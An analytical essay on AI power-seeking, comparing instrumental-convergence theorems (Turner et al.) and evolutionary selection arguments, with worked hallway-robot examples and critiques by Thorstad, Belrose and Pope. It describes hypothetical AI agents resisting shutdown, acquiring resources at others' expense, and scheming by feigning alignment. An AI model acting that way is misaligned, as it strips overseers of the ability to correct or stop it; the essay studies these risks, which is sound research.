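# Do selection arguments for AI resource acquisition escape the objections to the power-seeking theorems?

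## Two arguments that AI systems will acquire resources

Many people who study AI risk expect advanced AI systems to gather resources and power unless someone takes care to prevent it. Resources include money, computing hardware, energy and access to other machines, and power is roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Two largely separate arguments lead to this expectation. The first is that more resources usually help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent capable enough to notice this will try to get them. The second is that where many AI systems exist side by side, the ones that gain more resources last longer and spread further through copying, until they make up most of the systems running, whatever their designers intended.

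The argument from goals has a mathematical version, and critics have raised many objections to the mathematics. The argument from copying may avoid these objections because it does not need that mathematics, but that depends on what it assumes.

### Means that serve almost any end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument from goals its best-known early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He listed tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including self-protection and resource acquisition. He called them drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

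Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he argues that a capable enough robot will act to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess once unplugged. He argues that it will also seek resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it forms the subgoal of acquiring more of both. The argument doesn't require the robot to be greedy, to fear death or to be programmed to value its own survival, since it seeks survival and resources only because they help it play chess.

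Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals are convergent: reaching them would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unaltered, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without one, as people do when they file tax returns.

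On this view, even a modest goal can give an agent reason to acquire many resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check the count, and then to check the check, as long as checking sacrifices nothing it cares about and it has nothing better to do. But acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful. It also may not be worthwhile for an agent among rivals of similar strength, where Bostrom admitted that nobody fully understood the strategic considerations. His clearest case of resource acquisition is a single superintelligent agent with no serious opposition.

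In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) makes the thesis easier to test by replacing the "wide range" of final goals with a random draw, which represents our ignorance of what the agent wants. On this reading, an instrumentally rational agent whose final goals are drawn at random is more likely than not to pursue the convergent means. Tarsney separates this default tendency from the further claim that it would lead to catastrophe. That claim also assumes that developers would struggle to be sure they had trained the tendency out before deployment, and that a superhuman agent with the tendency would do immense harm. Both arguments examined here concern only the tendency.

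### Reward functions and optimal policies

Proving anything about "most goals" requires a formal model of an agent and its goal. The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

Suppose a robot is in a hallway. Its environment consists of states, which are the situations it can be in, and actions, which move it from one state to another. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a landing, where it can enter a workshop or a library and then remain there. It cannot stay in the hallway or on the landing.

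A reward function defines what counts as doing well in an environment by assigning a number to each state. Suppose each time step in the workshop earns 1 and each time step elsewhere earns 0. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward under the given reward function. The definition uses expected reward because in some environments, unlike this one, an action can have several possible results. For the workshop reward, the optimal policy is to go right and then enter the workshop.

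If the single point of reward is in the library instead, the robot's optimal choice on the landing changes, but in the hallway it still goes right. If the point is in the shutdown state, going left is optimal. Two of the three reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown because more end states lie to the right than to the left, not because of anything particular to workshops or libraries.

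A power-seeking theorem generalises this count. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Resources matter because, like the landing, they keep options open. For most purposes, money is useful only because it can be exchanged for many different things, so an agent without it has fewer options.

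### Three conditions for selection

Selection arguments do not assume that AI systems have goals. They borrow their logic from evolutionary biology, where the standard statement comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment (differential propagation), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population will evolve while all three hold. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats these principles as a conditional statement, whereas Darwin's own summary generalises about actual species. The principles therefore do not establish that the conditions hold in any particular population, including a population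 of machines.

Lewontin's conditions apply to many kinds of systems because they specify so little. He required no particular mechanism of inheritance, and counted cultural transmission as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster.

An experiment that Lewontin reports shows that the principles apply even to things without minds. Spiegelman and his colleagues let an enzyme copy RNA molecules in a test tube, and copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a population that began with equal numbers of each would have about 1,450 mutants for each ordinary molecule after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute,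 so the mutant's advantage depended on the environment. The same is true of fitness, which biologists define as the expected rate at which a variant multiplies in a given environment.

The three conditions have fairly obvious counterparts in AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks goes through each condition and concludes that selection will favour AIs that gain influence at human expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same conditions to technologies more generally.

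There is a lot of variation among AI systems. Developers release many versions of a model with different weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training), and the same weights behave differently under different prompts (the written instructions that users and companies give the model). Here, a variant is any version of an AI system that differs from others in a trait its copies or successors inherit.

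Heredity is easy to establish for AI systems, since a copied file is identical to the original. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further for some purpose, usually preserves most of the model's behaviour. Hendrycks argues that heredity holds even when a company trains a new model from scratch, because the company reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Imitating a rival's product also counts as heredity.

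Differential propagation occurs when companies deploy one system widely and withdraw another. Hendrycks's example is Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which once had a near-monopoly on web browsing. Sites increasingly broke in it, users left for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Browsers spread without intending to, and Hendrycks states that AI systems need not intend to maximise their fitness either. The selection environment consists of the buyers, developers, regulators, rivals and physical limits that together determine what gets copied.

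As in biology, it is not always clear which individuals selection acts on. A prompt can spread from company to company while the models running it are replaced, and a company can succeed or fail along with every system it runs. Lewontin describes a fungus in which a mutant particle replicates faster than the normal one inside each cell, but organisms containing only the mutant die, so selection among organisms opposes selection among particles. Similarly, a trait that helps an AI system get a larger budget inside a firm might also ruin the firm.

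### Two forms of inference

A power-seeking theorem is a result about how one agent is likely to act, given a set of goals it might have. It assumes an environment with a particular layout, a definition of "most" goals, and an agent that acts optimally for whichever goal it has. It doesn't involve time or rivals, so it would apply to the hallway robot even if that were the only machine in the world.

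A selection argument runs from differences in growth to the make-up of a later population. Suppose that 1% of deployed AI agents belong to a variant that tends to acquire resources, and that this variant multiplies by 1.2 each month while all the others multiply by 1.1. (The figures are invented.) If $p_t$ is the acquisitive variant's share after $t$ months, then

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{1.2}{1.1}\right)^{t}$$

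After five years the right-hand side is about 1.87, which puts the share at roughly 65%. This result depends only on some agents being better at spreading than their competitors, not on what any of them wants or how good it is, in absolute terms, at getting it.

The two conclusions are logically independent. If acquisitive systems came to dominate the market, we could infer little from that alone about a newly trained model. A proof that most goals favour keeping options open also wouldn't establish which agents will exist in five years. The arguments also suit different settings. Bostrom's argument was strongest for an agent without rivals, but selection requires competing agents.

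Omohundro also pointed out a difference in foresight. In the 2008 talk, he observed that markets and natural selection can penalise only weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas an AI system that examines its own design can look for every weakness it might ever have. An agent that plans can seize resources because they would be useful in a situation it has never faced, but selection favours a trait only if it is already an advantage or comes with another trait that is.

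### The objections, and the question they raise

The instrumental convergence thesis is still disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, which neither the informal defences nor the theorems establish. Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis but doubts how much it predicts, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as conditional and tests it empirically, using a judge model to score the answers of successive saved versions of a language model for signs of convergent reasoning.

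Critics raise three objections to the theorems in particular. The measure objection is that "most reward functions" has no meaning until each reward function is given a weight, and the weighting that the theorems use may bear no relation to the goals that real training produces. The optimality objection is that results about optimal policies tell us little about trained systems, which rarely have one. The counting objection is that even if most possible goals favour power, it does not follow that an actual system's goal probably does, since developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues had already conceded much of this, noting that some reward functions may be more likely in practice than others, that learned policies in complex environments are seldom optimal, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

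The selection argument appears to avoid these objections, since the calculation above contains no weighting over goals, no optimal policy and no random draw. But it depends on two numbers that need support. The starting share of 1% is an assumption about which variants arise and how often, and if that share is zero, no growth rate can raise it. The monthly factor of 1.2 is an assumption about what the selection environment rewards, and it has to stay above 1.1 for five years. If field evidence about AI development and AI markets can support both numbers, the selection argument does avoid the objections. But if the numbers rest only on a guess about how possible variants are distributed, an assumption that selection finds the best of them, or the idea that resources help in most imaginable environments, the argument faces the measure, optimality and counting objections again.

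## How the power-seeking theorems are proved

### A model with resources in it

Omohundro and Bostrom stated the argument from goals informally. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the part about resources into a small mathematical model. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. A utility function scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores, and the agent follows the feasible plan with the highest total.

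The theorems concern a region that the agent is indifferent to, meaning that the region's score is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for such a region that yields new resources and eventually restores any it uses, roughly as solar panels replace the energy used to make them. If the agent could use those new resources elsewhere to do better than it ever could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region, because a plan that takes none can't do as well as one that takes some. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

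In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of $m$ bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. If the other regions start with a total of at least $m$ zeros, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the bits in the region the agent doesn't care about.

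The proofs take one utility function at a time and assume that the extra resources help with it. They don't show how many goals meet that condition, although MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), described the work as being about strategies that are useful for most possible ends. Both authors belonged to MIRI, a research institute. Turner and colleagues did count goals, using a model that doesn't represent resources separately.

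### Power as average attainable value

Their model is a Markov decision process, the formal name for the kind of environment the hallway robot lives in, with finitely many states and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. The exact definition is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

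Here $s$ is the state, $R$ is a reward function, and $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. $\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}$ is the average over reward functions $R$ drawn from $\mathcal D$. The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of the state, which is the highest expected discounted total reward that any policy can earn from $s$ under $R$.

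Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$ at the start, which the agent can't affect. The weights on all later steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step. The total itself usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The hallway makes a convenient test. Call the shutdown state on the left A, and the two rooms beyond the landing, the workshop and the library, B and C. Let each state's reward be an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In A the robot has no choices left and collects A's reward at every step, so the POWER of A is the average of a single draw, 1/2. On the landing the robot can pick the better room. The better of two draws is below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so its average is

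$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\frac{2}{3}$$

The landing therefore has more power than the shutdown state, but this depends on the distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if $\mathcal D$ always puts the only reward in the shutdown state, then shutdown has the greatest POWER. To say that shutdown has less power in general, they needed a way to compare states across many distributions.

The definition also assumes knowledge the agent may not have. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows, though the main theorems use the optimal version. Their example has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With uniform rewards and full patience,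 an agent scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows the way to three end states, and 5/6 if it knows the way to all five.

### The symmetry proof

The robot's optimal first move depends on its rewards. Suppose its only goal is to maximize its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so a single step on the landing makes no difference. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three end states.

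| Reward in A (shutdown) | Reward in B (workshop) | Reward in C (library) | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Right is optimal in four cases and left in two. (If the hallway and the landing have rewards too, there are 120 ways to arrange five different rewards, and right is optimal in 80 of them, which is the same proportion.)

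Listing every case is impractical in a large environment, so the proof swaps rewards instead. If a reward function makes left the only optimal move, then A has a higher reward than both B and C. Swapping the rewards of A and B gives B the highest reward, so right becomes the only optimal move. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so different reward functions that favour left always become different reward functions that favour right. Therefore, at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left.

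This argument requires only that the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left. In the hallway, the workshop is the copy of the shutdown state, and the library is an extra option. The argument doesn't depend on the specific numbers 10, 5 and 0. It also doesn't require anyone to compute an optimal policy, so it is useful in environments with thousands of states.

### What "most" means

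The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that result from rearranging which states get which rewards. In the paper, right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function $R$,

$$\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R):\text{only right is optimal}\}\;\ge\;\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R):\text{only left is optimal}\}$$

where # stands for the number of members. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split satisfies it. So does a reward function that assigns the same number to every state, because then both counts are zero. Where the right-hand side offers a useful extra option, Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse claim is false, which rules out an even split in every orbit.

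The theorems cover distributions over reward functions as well as single reward functions. A distribution that treats all states alike, such as the uniform one above, doesn't change when the states are rearranged, so its orbit has only one member and the inequality must hold for that member. Under uniform draws, going right is optimal with probability 2/3 and going left with probability 1/3. The 2/3 equals the landing's POWER only because the rewards ran from 0 to 1. If they ran from 0 to 10, the landing's POWER would be about 6.7, but the probability would still be 2/3.

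The theorem gives equal weight to every member of an orbit, however likely people are to specify it, so it does not give the probability that a real system has a particular kind of reward function. Suppose a developer only writes reward functions in which shutdown scores highest. Every one of that developer's robots goes left, and the theorem is still true, because it guarantees only that each of those reward functions has a rearranged counterpart under which the robot would go right, whether or not anyone would ever write it.

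### Conditions on the environment

For an agent that discounts future rewards, the copy must be exact, meaning that after we relabel the states in pairs, every course of events that can follow from going left must match, step for step, one that can follow from going right. The hallway example fails this test because going left brings the robot to its end state one step sooner than going right does. Adding an empty corridor between the hallway and the shutdown state would fix this, because the corridor would then pair with the landing and shutdown with the workshop. Without the corridor, the conclusion may still hold, but this proof doesn't establish it.

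The theorems also need conditions that prevent the agent from bypassing the choice. The result about power requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after going left. The result about optimal actions requires that no third action at the fork leads to the same states.

Turner described the exact match as a "pretty delicate graphical requirement" in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. He suspected that a near match would support a slightly weaker conclusion but had no proof. The paper also notes that irregular randomness in the environment can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy.

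An agent that maximises average reward is easier to analyse, because only the state or cycle of states where it ends up matters. Suppose a fork leads to two sets of possible endings with no states in common, and one set contains a copy of the other. Most reward functions then make it optimal to head for the larger set. So such an agent tends not to end up in any given state where it could remain forever, provided it can reach another such state. Shutdown is often modelled as a state with no exit, so the agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Similarly, a robot tends not to end up idling forever at one particular spot in a room, but it may pass through that spot, because it can leave again.

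Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They discard the usual score and consider every possible reward function over the game's states. If the player moves left into a ghost, the game ends at once on a single final screen. Because other moves can still lead to thousands of endings, most reward functions favour staying alive.

This depends on what the final screen shows. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what would happen if the game always ended on the same screen. Turner replied that agents maximising average reward would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. Filan suggested that this made average-reward agents a poor model of how smart agents behave, and Turner agreed that it is better to look at very patient agents that still discount the future slightly. The theorem applies only if the modeller treats different endings as different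 states, even though the ghosts are equally deadly either way.

An action that gains more power can also be less likely to be optimal. In the interview, Turner gives the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could spend an extra step upgrading the ability to include it. The upgrade adds power, but for almost every destination it is better to teleport immediately. The paper contains a small environment with the same feature. With uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3.

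None of these theorems mentions resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, by extrapolation, that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. Applying their result to money or computing hardware also requires assuming that holding these things gives an agent a larger set of endings to choose from, with the symmetry the theorem requires.

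### Removing optimality

The swap argument relies on only one fact about the robot, which is that it changes direction when A and B exchange rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) made this fact their central assumption and dropped the rest.

They represent an agent by a function $p(X\mid\theta)$, the probability that it brings about one of the outcomes in the set $X$ when its decision procedure has the setting $\theta$. The setting may be a reward function, but it can be any input with parts that one can rearrange. A procedure is retargetable from left to right if there is a single rearrangement $\phi$ such that, for every setting $\theta$,

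$$p(\text{left}\mid\theta)>p(\text{right}\mid\theta)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;p(\text{right}\mid\phi\cdot\theta)>p(\text{left}\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

The same rearrangement turns any setting that favours left into one that favours right. As before, different settings have different counterparts, so in every orbit at least as many settings favour right as favour left. The proof doesn't assume that the agent chooses the best outcome, or even a good one.

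The paper also strengthens the count. If $n$ rearrangements each have this effect, and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit favour right as favour left. In the hallway, one can swap A with B or with C, so $n$ is 2, which matches the four cases against two in the table above. If the options on the right contain 500 copies of those on the left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions in each orbit as going left. Turner and colleagues had conjectured something like this in their earlier paper.

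Many imperfect decision procedures are retargetable. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so it usually picks a good outcome but sometimes a bad one. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that score above some threshold. The results also cover agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn outcomes, and quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of outcomes. They even cover an agent that always picks the worst outcome. More generally, they hold for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, if the larger set contains the necessary copies. Here is how several procedures behave under the six assignments of 10, 5 and 0.

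| Decision procedure | Right more likely | Equally likely | Left more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational (temperature 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer (threshold 3) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks A | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the last procedure falls outside the theorem, since no change of setting affects what it does. The random chooser pursues nothing, and it goes right two times out of three because two of the three outcomes are on the right. It must choose an outcome at random and then reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

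To apply this to machine learning, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision procedure. The setting $\theta$ is the reward function used in training, and $p$ is the probability that the trained policy leads to a given outcome. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to find its way out of the first room. No choice of reward for items can make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in the required way. A better algorithm might train a policy that stays in the first room because a key there earns more reward than a sword in a later room. If the two rewards are swapped, training produces a policy that goes for the sword.

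From such cases they speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method must be able to train systems for many different tasks. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about AI development, not part of the proof. The theorem requires, more specifically, that whenever training produces a policy that doesn't seek power, a rearranged reward function produces one that does.

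The theorem also supports opposite predictions about the same moment in a game, depending on whether the rearranged rewards attach to actions or to final outcomes. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If $\theta$ assigns rewards to actions, a retargetable procedure tends not to climb down, because four of the five actions are something else. If $\theta$ instead assigns rewards to final outcomes, and the player will die without climbing down, a retargetable procedure tends to climb down, because survival leaves more outcomes within reach. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful in practice.

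Without the assumption of optimality, the theorem still compares the numbers of settings within an orbit and gives each setting equal weight. In the stronger version, the set of settings must include the rearrangements that the proof uses, but it doesn't have to include every possible one. Restricting the set to reward functions that developers might plausibly write therefore requires showing that the swapped versions belong in it too. Even then, the theorem establishes only that those versions are numerous, and developers could still use them less often than the originals.

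## Three objections to the theorems, and the replies

The measure objection starts from the fact that training need not produce the members of an orbit equally often.

### The weighting of reward functions

Suppose that developers want robots that accept shutdown. Their training makes the shutdown state A the best of the three end states 90% of the time, and the workshop B and the library C the best 5% of the time each. Going left is then optimal 90% of the time. The theorem still holds, because swapping A with B, or A with C, gives two other distributions under which going right is optimal 95% of the time. Going right is therefore more often optimal under two of the three distributions, but the developers' training produces the third.

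More generally, let $n$ be the number of end states on the right, and let $w$ be how many times likelier training is to make A best than to make any particular one of them best. Then

$$P(\text{left is optimal})=\frac{w}{w+n}$$

In the example, $n$ is 2 and $w$ is 18. Left becomes the more likely choice once $w$ exceeds $n$, so with 500 rooms on the right, training would have to favour shutdown over each room by more than 500 to 1. That is hard to achieve if training sets each room's reward separately. But a developer can cover all 500 rooms with a single rule, such as a penalty for every step with the motors running, and the same rule would cover another 500.

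One of the five challenges that Thorstad (2024) raises in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, which he calls designer neutrality, is close to the measure objection. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. He argues that we learn at most that designers should apply some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may well be hard, but that needs its own argument. He makes the same complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, where the agent strips resources from the regions it cares little about. The weights on regions are inputs to the model, and if designers gave a large weight to the region where humans live, the agent would move resources into it.

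Turner tried to replace the even weighting with a more realistic one, a simplicity prior, which favours reward functions that a short computer program can calculate. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. A program for a reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours avoiding shutdown by adding instructions that swap the rewards. If those instructions take $k$ bits, the new reward function has at least about $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the old one, so a simplicity prior can't rule out power-seeking. But this guarantee is very weak. At 15 bits the factor is about 1 in 33,000, and a critic pointed out that the instructions must also describe the environment well enough to find a suitable swap, which would take far more than 100 bits. Turner may be right that the true figure is much higher than his bound, because there are many other ways to write a short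 power-seeking reward function, but his proof doesn't show this.

### How the modeller describes the states

Even a uniform weighting depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the shutdown room has three charging docks, the robot can choose where to shut down, and the modeller counts each dock as a separate state. There are now three end states on the left and two on the right. With independent random rewards, the probability that left is optimal rises from 1/3 to 3/5, although the robot and the hallway are essentially the same as before.

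Thorstad has a more elaborate version, the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so the theorem favours entering it.

A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. But then developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland, which is why Thorstad presents the example under the heading of threat durability, the requirement that a serious threat not have an easy fix. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. This second reply seems right to me only as a description of how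 capable systems usually treat near-identical situations, and accepting it weakens the theorems.

If counting states is little help in predicting whether an agent will enter Dreamland, it is also little help in predicting whether an agent will avoid a lone shutdown state.

The tendency can also vanish when states are described differently. Suppose the robot's controller always sends two signals, first a direction, then a 1 or a 2. If the robot went right, the second signal picks the workshop or the library. If it went left, its motors are off and the second signal does nothing. If a state is described only by the robot's location, there is one ending on the left and two on the right. If the description also includes a log of the signals, there are two endings on each side, and exactly as many rearrangements favour left as right.

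Turner worked out this effect on a larger scale. His agent sees a small black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions no longer change what it sees. Utility functions score outcomes, as reward functions score states, and Turner compared them under different descriptions of an outcome. The counts for a four-pixel picture are as follows.

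| What the utility function scores | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving the first move | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | at most 16 | survive |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | $4^{49}$, about $3\times10^{29}$ | survive, overwhelmingly |
| The whole sequence of pictures and actions | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | none |

With the last description, Turner concluded, optimal behaviour would tend to look like random twitching. Critics replied that one can add an action log to any environment without changing anything else, and that it would be odd if a log made an agent stop valuing survival. Many realistic environments may already contain something like a log, such as a security camera's recording. Turner accepted the mathematics but answered that a camera, unlike the log, stops recording the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed. He added that the goals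 people want to give AI systems are structured and seldom depend on arbitrary records of past actions. His point about structured goals is persuasive, but it relies on knowing which goals people choose, which the theorems were not supposed to require.

### What training does with reward

Turner himself later criticized the assumption of optimality. In May 2023 he added a warning to two of his earlier posts about the theorems. He still thought their narrow technical claims were correct but called them "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals we want them to have. He wrote that real policies are not optimal and that reward functions are not goals. Reward usually serves to adjust a network during training, roughly by making actions that earned more reward more likely. The trained system need not have reward as a goal or even represent it.

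An experiment that Thorstad discusses in his 2026 paper shows that an agent's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A theorem about the optimal policy for opening chests would not have predicted this, however well the agent did in training.

Thorstad (2024) raises a related objection, the wise fool problem. The theorems concern agents clever enough to overpower humanity, but they model them with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only part of human thinking. Thorstad distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system pursues internally, which may be far more complicated. This objection doesn't show that sophisticated agents lack a tendency to seek power, because a simple model can still get that tendency right. But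 someone has to explain why the result would carry over to sophisticated agents.

Retargetability, the property that Turner and Tadepalli substitute for optimality, answers part of the objection. It requires the trained behavior to change when the rewards are rearranged. Suppose that a robot begins training with a habit of going left. If A has the highest reward, it keeps going left. If B or C has the highest reward, training finds that reward and redirects the robot with probability $q$, and otherwise the robot keeps going left. The process is retargetable if $q$ is above 1/2, because the robot is then more likely to go right in four of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. If $q$ is below 1/2, the robot is more likely to go left in all six.

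Even a retargetable process may seldom produce power-seeking. With $q$ at 0.6, the chance of going right, averaged over the six arrangements, is

$$\frac{4\times0.6+2\times0}{6}=0.4$$

So most reward settings make the robot more likely to go right than left, but a robot trained on a randomly chosen setting will probably go left. The theorem counts the settings in which one result is more likely than the other, and ignores how much more likely it is.

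Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved. The conjecture is reasonable, but it needs evidence about how goals form in training.

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the gap between reward and goal more directly. They define training-compatible goals as those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

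The hallway example suggests why this might be so. If the robot never encountered A, B or C in training, its training rewards don't determine how it values them. All six arrangements are compatible with training, so the swap argument still applies. This version of the argument allows for an agent that learned something other than its reward function, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal and acts on it. Any claim about what is likely also still needs a weighting over the compatible goals. An even weighting is doubtful, because what a network learns about some states affects how it treats similar ones. A robot that learned to accept shutdown in a warehouse may also accept it in a hallway it has never seen.

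Thorstad expects this kind of generalisation to improve as systems become more capable and train on a broader range of situations. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies and refused to infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. But a chatbot's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what an agent with the means to act will do, and a handful of answers can't rule out rare failures.

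### When counting is evidence

The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably give an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The dispute is usually about whether there is such a reason.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a counting argument from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The argument is about scheming, which is when an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power later. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, whereas a system that isn't scheming must have benign motives. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

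They reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks overfit, meaning they fit their training data but fail on anything new. Suppose a network must label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs, and it has seen the correct labels for 990. There are 1,024 ways to label the remaining ten, all consistent with the training data, and only one is entirely correct. If each were equally likely, the network would do no better on those ten than a coin flip. Real networks usually do much better, because training favours some labellings over others.

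One response is that engineers avoid overfitting today because they worked out how, and nobody has yet worked out how to avoid scheming. That is a fair point about scheming, but it replaces the counting argument with a claim about what current training methods can achieve. Belrose and Pope say the counting argument lacks this kind of evidence.

Their criticism applies when someone uses the power-seeking theorems to predict what a trained system will do, but it doesn't affect the proofs. It also doesn't show that power-seeking is rare, since training that favours simple or profitable goals might favour ones that call for a lot of resources, such as increasing a company's revenue. Without the count, we have one less reason to expect power-seeking, but we still don't know how common it will be.

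Counting is a sound basis for prediction when the draws really are random, but developers don't choose goals at random. Programmers once gave a chess engine an evaluation function that assigned random values to positions, and had versions of the engine play each other. The versions that looked further ahead consistently won. The engine searches for extreme values, and a branch with more positions is more likely to contain one, so it tended to choose moves that left it with more legal moves later, which is also good chess strategy.

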